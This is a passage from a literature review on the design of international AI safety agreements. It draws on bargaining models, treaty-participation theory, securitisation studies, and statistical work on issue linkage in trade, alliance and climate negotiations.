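In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier argue that offering every state the same terms is wasteful because states have different compliance costs, but that tailoring terms through separate bilateral agreements multiplies the cost of negotiating. A single treaty with two classes of duty would avoid much of both problems, though some states in each class would still get terms that are too harsh or needlessly generous.

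### Counting the possible vetoes

More issues give each state more to object to. For example, if each state has an independent 1 percent chance of objecting to each issue, and a single objection defeats the whole text, then with *s* states and *i* issues the text passes with probability 0.99^(*s* × *i*).

| | One issue | Seven issues |
|---|---|---|
| 28 states | 75% | 14% |
| 90 states | 40% | 0.2% |

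The numbers of states and issues are roughly those of Bletchley and New Delhi, but the 1 percent is made up. Governments do adopt broad texts, which this calculation would make almost impossible, because drafters soften the wording until the objections disappear. To give 90 states and seven issues the same 75 percent chance as 28 states and one issue, drafters would have to reduce the chance that any one state objects on any one issue from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,200. A sentence recognising the importance of safety can meet that standard much more easily than a duty to halt dangerous training.

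Assuming independence is unrealistic, and it usually makes the chance of agreement look too low. A government that distrusts the whole process may object to all seven issues, but it can defeat the text only once. If every state either accepted all seven issues or objected to all of them, the chance of agreement among 90 states would be 40 percent instead of 0.2 percent. States also coordinate their positions. If the 90 formed ten blocs that each decided as one, there would be only 70 independent decisions, one per bloc on each issue, and the text would pass about 49 percent of the time. A government may also set aside an objection to one issue because it gains on another, or because it doesn't want to be blamed for a failed summit.

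The error can run the other way when states have opposite objections. If some governments reject any text that endorses open-weight models and others reject any text that mentions them without endorsing them, no clear wording on the subject will pass, however unlikely each objection looks on its own. Negotiators can then only leave the subject out or use wording that each side can interpret as it likes.

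The calculation also applies only where one state can defeat the text. If governments endorse a declaration individually, an objector can decline to sign without blocking it. However, if the host badly wants the United States and China to sign, each of them has something close to a veto.

Softening does more harm when there is no workable middle version. Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, studied such cases, including technical standards too different to blend. States may then agree on a watered-down standard that works worse than either original. In one of his examples, two states that split an asset equally each receive only a quarter of its full value, so both would prefer to toss a coin for all of it. For AI, one government might want tests before release and another monitoring afterwards. A compromise with a brief test and occasional monitoring could miss dangers that either full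 system would catch.

Urpelainen also found that linking issues can't leave either side worse off in two-party negotiations. With more parties, this is guaranteed only under certain conditions, such as a unanimity rule, because otherwise some states can make a deal at the expense of the rest. Unanimity gives every state a veto, which encourages weak wording but also protects small states from packages that would harm them.

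### Holding out for better terms

In the models in the previous section, agreements are easier to enforce among patient governments, because they care more about the future losses from cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that patience also makes agreements harder to reach. States first have to choose among several possible deals, and if they expect the chosen one to last, they will benefit for years from even slightly better terms. Each therefore has a reason to hold out until the other gives in.

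Fearon modelled this as a war of attrition between two states with two possible deals. State 1 gets *x* a year from the deal it prefers and *y* from the other, and state 2 gets whatever is left of a total of 1. Until one of them gives in, the states bear annual costs of *c*₁ and *c*₂ from having no agreement. If *r* is the rate at which they discount the future, and they don't settle at once, the expected delay in years is

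(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

For example, suppose one deal gives everything to state 1 (*x* = 1), the other gives everything to state 2 (*y* = 0), and both costs are 5. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected delay is one year. More patient governments, with a rate of 2 percent, would take five years on average.

The formula suggests that the effect of adding an issue to a package depends on the kind of issue. An issue over which the states mainly compete, such as whose companies will build subsidised data centres, increases the difference between the two deals and prolongs the standoff. An issue on which both states lose heavily while they wait shortens it. In the example with a 10 percent discount rate, halving the difference between the deals would cut the delay from a year to just under six months, and doubling the losses from having no agreement would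 cut it to six months.

A package may also give negotiators more possible compromises, whereas the model allows only two deals. Fearon acknowledged that theory gives no clear prediction when states can make any offer they like. They should agree at once if they know each other's limits, but otherwise a state may still hold out to show that it needs a better offer.

Fearon's examples come from world trade talks, which cover many products at once. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions only when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass in 1990 and again in 1993 while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. This dispute held up agreement on all the other issues. He noted that domestic politics and the complexity of the talks also contributed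 to the delay, along with hard bargaining.

If governments expect that nobody will enforce an agreement, they have little reason to fight over its terms. Fearon predicted that they would not bargain at all, discuss how to make monitoring possible, or commit to vague agreements for political purposes. Governments at a summit may be able to settle seven themes in a few days because none of them expects the text to bind them. By the same reasoning, slow and bitter talks over inspections could be a good sign, since they may suggest that governments expect to have to follow the rules.

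The model also implies that states hold out less when an agreement's benefits will be short-lived. AI negotiators could therefore write testing rules that expire after two years. A government that disliked the terms would soon have another chance to change them, but it would also lose less by cheating near the end.

### When a shallow treaty does more good

Large groups may also be unable to make credible threats to punish a defector. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) examines when a treaty can hold together all the countries that share a problem. In a simple version with invented numbers, a country pays 2.5 to cut its pollution, and every country gains 1 from each country that cuts. If three countries all cut, each is better off by 0.5. Each keeps cutting because it knows that if it stopped, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing and so would stop too.

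With ten countries, each gains 7.5 when all ten cut. If one stops, the other nine still gain 6.5 each and would only hurt themselves by abandoning their cuts, so they let it go unpunished. All ten could keep cooperating if cutting cost 9.5, but each would then gain only 0.5. Barrett concluded that all the world's countries can cooperate fully only when the total gain from doing so is small. He assumed identical countries, so the result is less discouraging for a problem that depends mostly on two or three countries.

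Barrett also found that states' respect for their treaty obligations makes little difference to this limit. The worst a member can do by cheating is behave as though it had left the treaty, so a punishment strong enough to stop countries from leaving will also stop them from cheating. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), he criticised the Kyoto climate negotiators for concentrating on targets and timetables and neglecting participation and enforcement.

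If a deep treaty can hold only a few countries, a shallower one may achieve more. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett slightly relaxed the usual assumption about rationality and found that countries often do better with a treaty that all of them join. Its target gives them the largest total payoff possible while keeping everyone in. Such a treaty is "broad but shallow", but it is still specific about how much each country must do. Finus and Maus likewise showed in *Modesty may pay!* that modest pollution targets can attract enough extra members to make a treaty more successful, though it still falls short of full cooperation.

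*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) gives formulas for when this works. In them, *w* is the weight that members' promises give to each other's welfare, from 0 (complete selfishness) to 1 (equal weight). In suitable units, each of *m* members contributes *w*(*m* − 1), and countries are willing to stay in if *m* is at most 1 + 2/*w*. The next table applies these formulas to a world of 21 identical countries.

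| Treaty | *w* | Members | Contribution of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Modest | 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 42 |
| Very weak | 0.01 | 21 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Ambitious, with ten countries committed to joining | 1 | 10 | 9 | 90 |

The modest treaty attracts so many more members that each contributes as much as in the ambitious one, since every member's effort benefits more partners. But once all 21 countries have joined, weakening the terms further attracts no new members and only reduces contributions. The very weak treaty achieves less than the ambitious treaty with three members. And if ten countries would join whatever the terms, as EU members might join a treaty together, the ambitious design achieves the most. Harstad added that a better design may require more of the willing countries and less of the others, much as in Gilligan's model.

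Breadth may also shorten a treaty's life. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long, 2022) describes a trade-off between narrow, deep, long-lasting agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones.

In these environmental models, each new member has pollution of its own to cut. An AI agreement gains much less from extra members if they have no dangerous training to limit. Weaker terms could still be worthwhile if they brought in the United States or China. Once both had joined, though, weakening the limits on training to attract eighty more countries would reduce safety and gain very little.

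## Studies of how calling something a security threat changes negotiations

In the models in the previous two sections, each government's preferences are fixed. If a state accepts at most four weeks of testing, negotiators have to work within that limit. Researchers who study securitisation think the limit can change, because a government that fears for its survival may accept burdens and intrusions it would refuse in an ordinary policy dispute.

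### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the best-known members of the Copenhagen School of security studies, set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone with authority, usually a political leader, declares that an urgent danger threatens the existence of something valuable and that normal procedures are too slow to stop it. The valuable thing, which they call the referent object, is often the state but can also be an economy, a culture or a species. An audience whose consent the speaker needs, such as a parliament, the armed forces or the public, then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the speaker can take exceptional measures, such as spending money in secret or suspending rights.

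Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes declaring something a security threat as a speech act, meaning that the words change the situation as well as describing it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful declaration shows only that the speaker was persuasive, not that the danger is real.

International talks have several audiences at once. A president who wants limits on AI training has to convince both the legislature at home and the other governments in the negotiations. A warning about a foreign rival may win over the legislature but alienate the rival.

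Macrosecuritisation means presenting something as a danger to a group larger than any state, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. Buzan and Wæver (2009) developed the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*. Until then, the Copenhagen School had concentrated on states and similar groups, partly because these easily treat one another as threats. It is much harder to find an audience that can authorise emergency measures on behalf of humanity.

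Olaf Corry distinguished threats from risks in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), a study of climate politics. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) describes a threat as leading directly to harm and a risk as a condition that makes future harm possible. Governments can try to defeat threats but have to keep managing risks. Rhinard and colleagues developed a three-way version of this distinction, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used. The next table applies it to AI.

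| How a government treats AI | What its leaders say | What they may then do |
|---|---|---|
| As a threat | AI, or a rival who has it, could destroy us | Run secret programmes, use emergency powers |
| As a risk | Some ways of building AI could lead to disaster | Require safety margins and monitoring |
| As ordinary politics | AI has costs and benefits | Trade safety off against growth and other goals |

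Governments could adopt many proposed AI safety rules without calling AI a security threat. In 2023 the Biden administration required developers of very large models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count this as ordinary politics, since drug and aircraft makers have similar duties. But they think governments would probably have to securitise AI, meaning present it as a security threat, before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. If so, the most demanding agreements are the ones that most need AI to be presented this way.

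### Two opposed predictions for AI

Optimists can argue that a threat to survival brings in heads of government, who can overrule the trade and industry officials who would otherwise weaken a commitment. The exceptional measures governments take in response can also include accepting unusual limits on themselves. For example, a government might admit foreign inspectors to its data centres to prevent a catastrophe, even if it would never do so to protect consumers.

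Some evidence supports the effect on attention. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* credits the Bletchley summit, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's public conversation with Elon Musk afterwards, with bringing long-term risks to the front of the safety debate. The same year, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that the European Commission's president repeated the warning to the European Parliament.

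Pessimists expect defence and intelligence agencies to take over the subject and classify the test results that other states would need to check compliance. Leaders would share sensitive information only with allies, which would exclude most countries. They would also worry more about relative advantage. In a formula by the political scientist Joseph Grieco, a state's payoff from a deal is

*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

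where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is how much it minds the difference. Suppose a limit on training is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If *k* is zero, both sign. If *k* is 2 for the United States, its payoff is 3 − 2 × 2, or −1, and it refuses an agreement that would have made it safer.

A wider agenda would also be less useful if a government regards advanced chips as weapons, because it will hesitate to offer them to any state that might pass them to a rival. The government may then have little to trade other than training courses for officials.

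Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* finds a contradiction in a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. They expected states to rush to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental tasks. They predicted "a security dilemma of existential nature", in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the others feel less safe. But they also thought that unmanaged AI would endanger its creators as much as its users. A leader who believed that would have less reason to race.

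The two predictions therefore assume different fears. American and Chinese leaders have a reason to cooperate if they both fear losing control of AI, but if each mainly fears the other's AI, calling AI a security threat gives them a reason to develop it faster.

### How officials and scientists describe the danger

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied which fear dominates in the United States by analysing 25 documents and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and two news outlets (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and noted which appeared together.

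Different parts of the US government described AI differently. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times in its 2019 report. Militarisation accounted for 10.67 percent of the codings in that report and regulation for 3.34 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarisation accounted for 1.60 percent and regulation for 20.32 percent. A 2024 State Department statement used neither threat nor risk language.

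Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mostly attributed these differences to each body's mandate. They also considered whether the president's party mattered, since most of the threat-based documents came from the first Trump administration, but they had too few documents to tell.

The scientists in the sample more often spoke of a danger to humanity. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between researchers from several countries, warned of catastrophic risks but called for research and international governance instead of emergency powers. The Center for AI Safety's warning was closer to threat language because it compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By contrast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presented China as a danger to the United States and the "free world".

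Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled public statements by American and Chinese technical and policy leaders. Some in each country feared that AI systems could escape human control, or that AI could rapidly improve itself in an intelligence explosion. This overlap is encouraging for a shared framing of the threat, but a collection of prominent statements can't show how common these fears are, or whether the officials who would negotiate an agreement share them.

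Governments may also use the same word for different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared policy texts that the European Union, the United States and China issued between 2023 and 2025. They scored how much more often than chance other words appeared within about fifteen words of "safety", from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for words that always appear together.

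| | Words most closely associated with safety |
|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.517), security (0.319), trustworthy AI (0.270) |
| United States | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342), risk mitigation (0.225) |
| China | stability (0.242), testing (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) |

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese negotiator could accept a sentence about *anquan* with social order in mind while an American negotiator takes it to mean software that doesn't fail.

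Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name, and that coordination fails as a result. This goes further than their evidence. The EU's AI Act is a law about products, Biden's order was an instruction to federal agencies, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative is a statement of foreign policy, so the vocabulary would differ even if the three governments had the same worries. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Governments that associate safety with different words can still agree that an AI model must not help anyone build a biological weapon.

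Discourse analysis can show who used a frame, in front of which audience, and how others responded, but it can't show that the frame caused an agreement to succeed or fail. Rivalry with China may have led the commission to write about adversaries, and the same rivalry could have blocked an agreement whatever words the commission used. To isolate the effect of the words, researchers would need to compare similar talks under different frames, or vary the frame at random, as some survey experiments do. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend treating AI as a risk because they expect this to make cooperation last longer. Their recommendation fits the theory, but their evidence comes from statements rather than negotiations.

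### Why states rarely act together against threats to humanity

In his doctoral dissertation (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears examined the proposals for international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He argued that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree, because no world authority can take emergency measures for humanity. When their leaders fear one another more than the common danger, they put national power first. He thought this was more likely when the balance of power was unstable, when domestic groups with an interest in national security influenced the government, and when leaders saw the rival as the main threat.

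However, Sears defined failure partly by the result. An attempt at macrosecuritisation fails if states don't respond strongly enough to reduce the danger, so failed attempts leave humanity exposed by definition. The claim that leaders' focus on the nation contributed to the weak response needs evidence, since rivalry could have produced both the focus and the response.

The history of biological weapons suggests that national security and humanity's security don't always conflict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states first gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, but everyone benefited. They see a similar possibility in AI. If the American government made companies protect their models from Chinese theft, the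 models would also be harder for terrorists to steal. However, a treaty has less left to change when states act first. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required little further change from it.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, are more pessimistic than Sears. They find that every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far, and that scholars have offered only scattered explanations, partly because they neglect unsuccessful cases. Sears counted the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as at least a partial success. They seem to disagree about what counts as success, since those limits kept the number of nuclear states low but left the existing arsenals in place.

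Weapons can also become part of how a state sees itself. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that the nuclear powers' need for a stable identity, which scholars call ontological security, makes them less willing to disarm. Lewis-Jones recommends repairing relations between the great powers first. If leadership in AI becomes part of American or Chinese identity in the same way, better evidence about the dangers may not be enough to persuade either country to accept limits.

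Hobson and Corry doubt that governments should want macrosecuritisation to succeed. Someone has to decide what humanity's survival requires, and Hobson and Corry fear that a security elite in the most powerful states would present its own interests as everyone's. They also warn that applying emergency thinking to risks could make exceptional measures permanent, since some risk will always remain. This is a reason to be cautious about the risk-based approach that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer. The concern about elites also matters for participation, because states have little reason to trust limits that others wrote in humanity's name.

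### From safety to security in Britain and the United States

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute will study chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also says that a new team will work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and that the institute will work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on the risks of frontier AI.

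The security frame thus removed some issues from the institute's remit and added or emphasised others. Fraud is a serious crime, but not a catastrophic risk of the kind discussed at the Bletchley summit. The announcement also didn't mention loss of control over AI, but Kyle (2025) mentioned it ten days later in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

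The government insisted that the institute's work would not change, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards the military and national security uses of frontier AI. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, linked the new name to the refusal to sign in Paris and described both as a move away from safety.

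In a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), a minister promised to share the institute's research "with our allies". China signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not a British ally. The promise does not rule out sharing some findings more widely, but pessimists would expect this kind of language.

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name. Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he gave the centre many national security tasks.

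The centre would test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", under voluntary agreements with developers. The word "demonstrable" may disadvantage work on losing control of future systems, because researchers can't fully demonstrate a danger in a system that doesn't exist yet. The centre would also assess adversaries' AI systems and look for backdoors in them. The US Department of Commerce also wanted it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

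These instructions affect negotiations more directly than the change of name does. An institute that tests models for biological dangers could produce evidence useful to every government. But if the institute must also assess rivals and secure American dominance, a foreign government may doubt its neutrality, which could make its tests harder to use in an international agreement. Both institutes kept working on some catastrophic risks, so neither case shows that treating AI as a security issue displaces work on safety.

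### Climate change in the Security Council

In April 2007 Britain used its month as president of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first debate on climate change and security. The Council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. More than fifty states spoke in the debate, but the Council adopted no text. Pacific island states welcomed the debate because rising seas threatened their existence. Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, objected that the subject belonged in UN bodies where every state has a seat. China's delegate described climate change as mainly a question of sustainable development.

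In December 2021, Ireland and Niger tried to give the UN Security Council a lasting role in climate security. Their draft resolution called for the UN to include climate-related security risks in its conflict prevention work and for the secretary-general to produce a report within two years. More than a hundred states co-sponsored it. Twelve Council members voted in favour, China abstained, and India and Russia voted against. The draft failed because Russia's vote counted as a veto.

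Russia argued that the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts. India's delegate called the draft an attempt to securitise climate action. He said such decisions belonged in the UN climate convention, which nearly all states have joined, and that moving them to the Council would let a few states decide without most developing countries. He also accused rich countries of failing to deliver the climate finance they had promised.

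India's objection matches the prediction that framing an issue as a security threat leads to exclusion, but most states evidently did not share India's objection. Many of the co-sponsors were developing countries without a seat on the Council. The security frame gave small island states a way to get the great powers to listen.

The draft was also modest. In Corry's terms, it treated climate change as a risk to manage through reports and better planning, and it authorised no emergency measures. India and Russia still opposed it because of which body would manage the risk. Calling AI a "risk" instead of a "threat" may therefore not prevent a fight, because other governments may care more about who will hold the power than about the word.

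E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* argues more broadly that presenting climate change as a security threat led states to treat it as a matter of national interest and so prevented more concerted action. The Council's record gives this little support, because the main climate negotiations stayed under the UN convention throughout, and governments had pursued their national interests there long before 2007.

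The veto also does not prove that the security framing was to blame. Russia exports oil and gas and might have opposed a larger UN role on climate under any description. In March 2017, Russia and China both voted for a resolution, adopted unanimously by the Council, that recognised climate change as one of the factors affecting stability in the Lake Chad region. Four years later, Russia vetoed a general mandate on climate and security, and China would not support it. Relations between the powers had also worsened by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that governments seeking a security text on AI would do better to name a specific danger, such as AI-designed pathogens, than to ask for authority over AI security as a whole.

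## Statistical studies of past negotiations

A few Security Council votes can't show how often a wide agenda helps or hurts. A larger sample might, but most data sets on international agreements list only the ones that governments concluded, so they leave out talks that collapsed because the package was too ambitious.

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that governments start 100 negotiations on narrow agendas and 100 on broad ones. Seventy of the narrow negotiations produce treaties, with an average of 20 members, and 40 of the broad ones produce treaties, with an average of 30. A researcher who looks only at the treaties would see that the broad ones have more members and might advise negotiators to add issues. If the researcher also counts each failed negotiation as zero members, the average is 14 for narrow agendas and 12 for broad ones, which supports the opposite advice.

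Trade negotiations fail often enough that studying only signed agreements can mislead. *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken 2021) used press releases, leaked diplomatic cables and archived web pages to trace the preferential trade agreements that the United States and Canada tried to negotiate between 1980 and 2020. It counted an attempt as failed if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no plans to meet in the next 12. By that rule, 46 percent failed. Earlier research had found that democracies are more likely to sign trade agreements with one another, but most of the failed talks in Konken's data were with autocratic developing countries. The two governments had tried to reach agreements with such partners, but a list of signed treaties omits those attempts.

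In *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, Konken and Lee (2021) compared these trade talks with bilateral talks on investment treaties, which cover fewer subjects. About half of the trade talks failed, against about a third of the investment talks. This is some evidence that breadth makes failure more likely, but trade agreements also tend to be deeper, which could also explain the difference. With only 241 observations, Konken and Lee relied mainly on case histories. In one case, Canada and India discussed a very broad agreement for years. The talks lost momentum after both countries changed leaders, and relations then soured over Sikh separatism, so the talks might have failed even with a shorter agenda.

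### Five obstacles to measuring linkage

*Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) lists five difficulties in measuring the effects of issue linkage: handling talks with many parties, identifying linkage, finding failed negotiations, identifying enforcement problems and dealing with missing records.

Many researchers analyze multilateral talks by splitting them into pairs of states. An agreement among 28 countries then becomes 378 pairs, as if governments had made 378 separate decisions. Using simulated data where the right answer was known, Poast showed in *Misusing dyadic data to analyze multilateral events* that this produces substantial bias. The alternative is to treat each group of states as one observation, which Poast calls a *k*-ad, where *k* is the number of members. But 20 states can form more than a million different groups, so researchers have to sample from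 the groups that never formed.

Linkage is hard to identify because a treaty may cover two issues even if no government traded a concession on one for a concession on the other, and governments may have made such a trade without mentioning it in the final text. An offer that the other side rejected may survive only in diplomatic correspondence, if at all, so records of linkage are likely to be least complete for talks that failed.

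Enforcement problems matter because, as Downs and colleagues argued, researchers can learn little from compliance unless a state had a reason to cheat. To test whether linkage helps states keep promises, researchers need to study agreements that states had a reason to break.

### Trade offers in European alliance talks

In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) avoided most of these obstacles by studying European military alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. The study added original data on failed negotiations to an existing database of alliance treaties, then used matching to compare talks that included an offer of trade cooperation with otherwise similar talks that did not. These offers substantially raised the probability of agreement. Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports an increase of 36 percentage points.

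Matching can account only for differences that researchers have measured. If governments made trade offers mainly when talks were already going well, the offers would look more effective than they were. If they saved offers for the most difficult partners, the estimate would be too low.

The effect also depended on the period. Trade offers had no positive effect on alliance talks from 1815 to 1859, but they helped over the next 85 years. One possible reason is that the wave of European trade treaties began only in 1860, with an agreement between Britain and France, so earlier offers may have been worth less or harder to believe.

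*Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) examines compliance in alliances with buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. These states are a hard case because they are so prone to invasion that allies hesitate to promise them help and are tempted to abandon them. According to the dissertation, buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than buffer states in other alliances. Third parties also attacked them less, and their allies committed fewer opportunistic violations.

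Trade provisions may not fully explain the results, since a state that wants to trade with a buffer state may already have a stronger interest in defending it. The results also do not necessarily confirm the models in which cheating on one issue ends cooperation on another. Boram Lee points out in *Organizing for Issue Linkage* that states that negotiate an alliance and a trade pact together rarely make enforcement of one depend on the other. The trade provisions may instead work by increasing how much the allies have already invested in the relationship.

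Allies also usually share an enemy, whereas the United States and China would negotiate about AI as rivals, so the results may not apply to them.

### Farm trade and the climate talks

Linking issues can also change what a government is willing to concede, by changing who lobbies it. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Agriculture had been among the hardest sectors to open to trade because farmers resisted foreign competition. When negotiators linked farm products to industrial goods, manufacturers stood to lose if the talks failed, so they had a reason to press for concessions on farming. The statistical analysis indicates that linkage within an institution encouraged both Japan and Europe to open their farm markets.

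This result concerns the depth of commitments, because the governments changed policies they had long protected. But governments choose when to link issues, and they may do so when they already expect farmers to lose the argument at home. Davis partly addressed this with case studies of why countries linked issues and how the link shifted domestic politics. The period also includes the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, where, according to Fearon, the dispute over farm subsidies delayed everything else for years. Linkage may therefore both deepen commitments and delay them.

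An AI negotiation could work the same way if it gave powerful companies a stake in safety rules. For example, Chinese cloud companies that wanted American chips might press the Chinese government to accept testing if that was the only way to get them. A chapter on AI literacy would give no industry a comparable reason to lobby.

States don't always add issues to help a deal along. McKibben (2014), in *To Link or Not to Link?*, studied when states lengthen or shorten an agenda at the UN climate conferences in Bali in 2007 and Copenhagen in 2009. McKibben used webcasts of the sessions to record whether each state proposed a new issue or tried to remove one (*Web Appendix for "To Link or Not to Link?"*). In Copenhagen, Sierra Leone wanted to add forest law enforcement, while Brazil wanted to leave carbon capture and storage for later conferences. States tried to add issues in about 21 percent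 of the observations and to remove them in about 11 percent.

McKibben used each state's vulnerability to climate change and income per person to estimate how much it would suffer without an agreement. The study also measured how much room states had for trades, based on how differently they valued the issues already on the agenda. More room for trades was associated with fewer attempts to add issues among the states with the most to lose from failure, and with more attempts to remove issues among the largest emitters. The corresponding effects were not statistically significant for states that faced little harm from failure or had low emissions.

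A climate agreement would burden large emitters the most, so they have a reason to remove issues just as a deal becomes possible. Frontier states are in a similar position on AI because limits on training would mostly burden them. If so, a call from Washington or Beijing to remove issues from a crowded agenda might be an attempt to save the safety provisions or to break up a package that would have worked. To tell which, negotiators would have to look at which issue the state wanted to remove.

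McKibben's measures are fairly coarse. They assign each state's position mostly by whether the Kyoto Protocol lists it among the industrialised countries, and they count a state that said nothing about an issue as moderately flexible on it. The data come from only two conferences. The study explains why states change an agenda, but not whether the change produces a better agreement.

Jepsen (2013), in *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed*, addressed that second question more directly by studying 25 linkages from the negotiations that produced the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Copenhagen Accord. The study compared combinations of conditions across the cases instead of estimating an average effect. Linkage allowed negotiators to craft package deals, but only when there was leadership, potential gains from trading, and a process that the parties regarded as legitimate.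 Even then, linkage had so far brought unnecessary transaction costs.

### What attracts members to environmental treaties

*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compares the terms of 211 environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country, with the number of states that ratified each one up to 2006. The analysis adjusts for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open. The next table gives the estimates, with 95 percent ranges calculated from their standard errors.

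| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |

Quantified targets discouraged some countries from joining, as models of a trade-off between participation and depth predict. Monitoring and enforcement had no clear effect, but the uncertainty ranges are too wide to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. Treaties that offered financial or technical assistance had many more members. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a treaty with both targets and assistance for all members would gain about 25 percent more ratifications than a treaty with neither.

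Bernauer and colleagues concluded that governments don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract members. This is encouraging for supporters of a package that combines AI safety rules with help for poorer countries, but the figure of 648 percent should be read cautiously. An increase that large would turn a treaty with 20 members into one with about 150. Treaties that offer aid to developing countries tend to be those that need nearly every country to join, and diplomats may have promoted them more heavily for that reason. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't fully control for such influences.

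The studies also recorded only whether a treaty had each feature. A quantified target counted even if members would have met it anyway, and an enforcement clause counted even if it was never used. If governments knew that most such clauses were harmless, they had no reason to avoid them, and the finding would not apply to inspectors with real access to data centres.

Selection is a further problem because negotiators may have kept the most difficult subjects off the agenda or softened the targets before anyone signed. Bernauer and colleagues accepted that depth and participation could conflict at that earlier stage, and that they had probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter states. Their main findings held when they repeated the analysis for richer and poorer, larger and smaller, and democratic and autocratic countries.

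Two of the same researchers, Spilker and Koubi, reached a less optimistic result with a different design, which followed the ratification decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. They found that countries were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, and also less likely to ratify if their legislatures had to approve by a supermajority. The United States Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, so a "hard" AI treaty would face both obstacles in one of the two countries that matter most.

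AI safety also resembles a global public good, and treaties on global public goods had about 45 percent fewer ratifications than treaties on domestic ones, as theories of free-riding would predict.

### When campaigners support a linked deal

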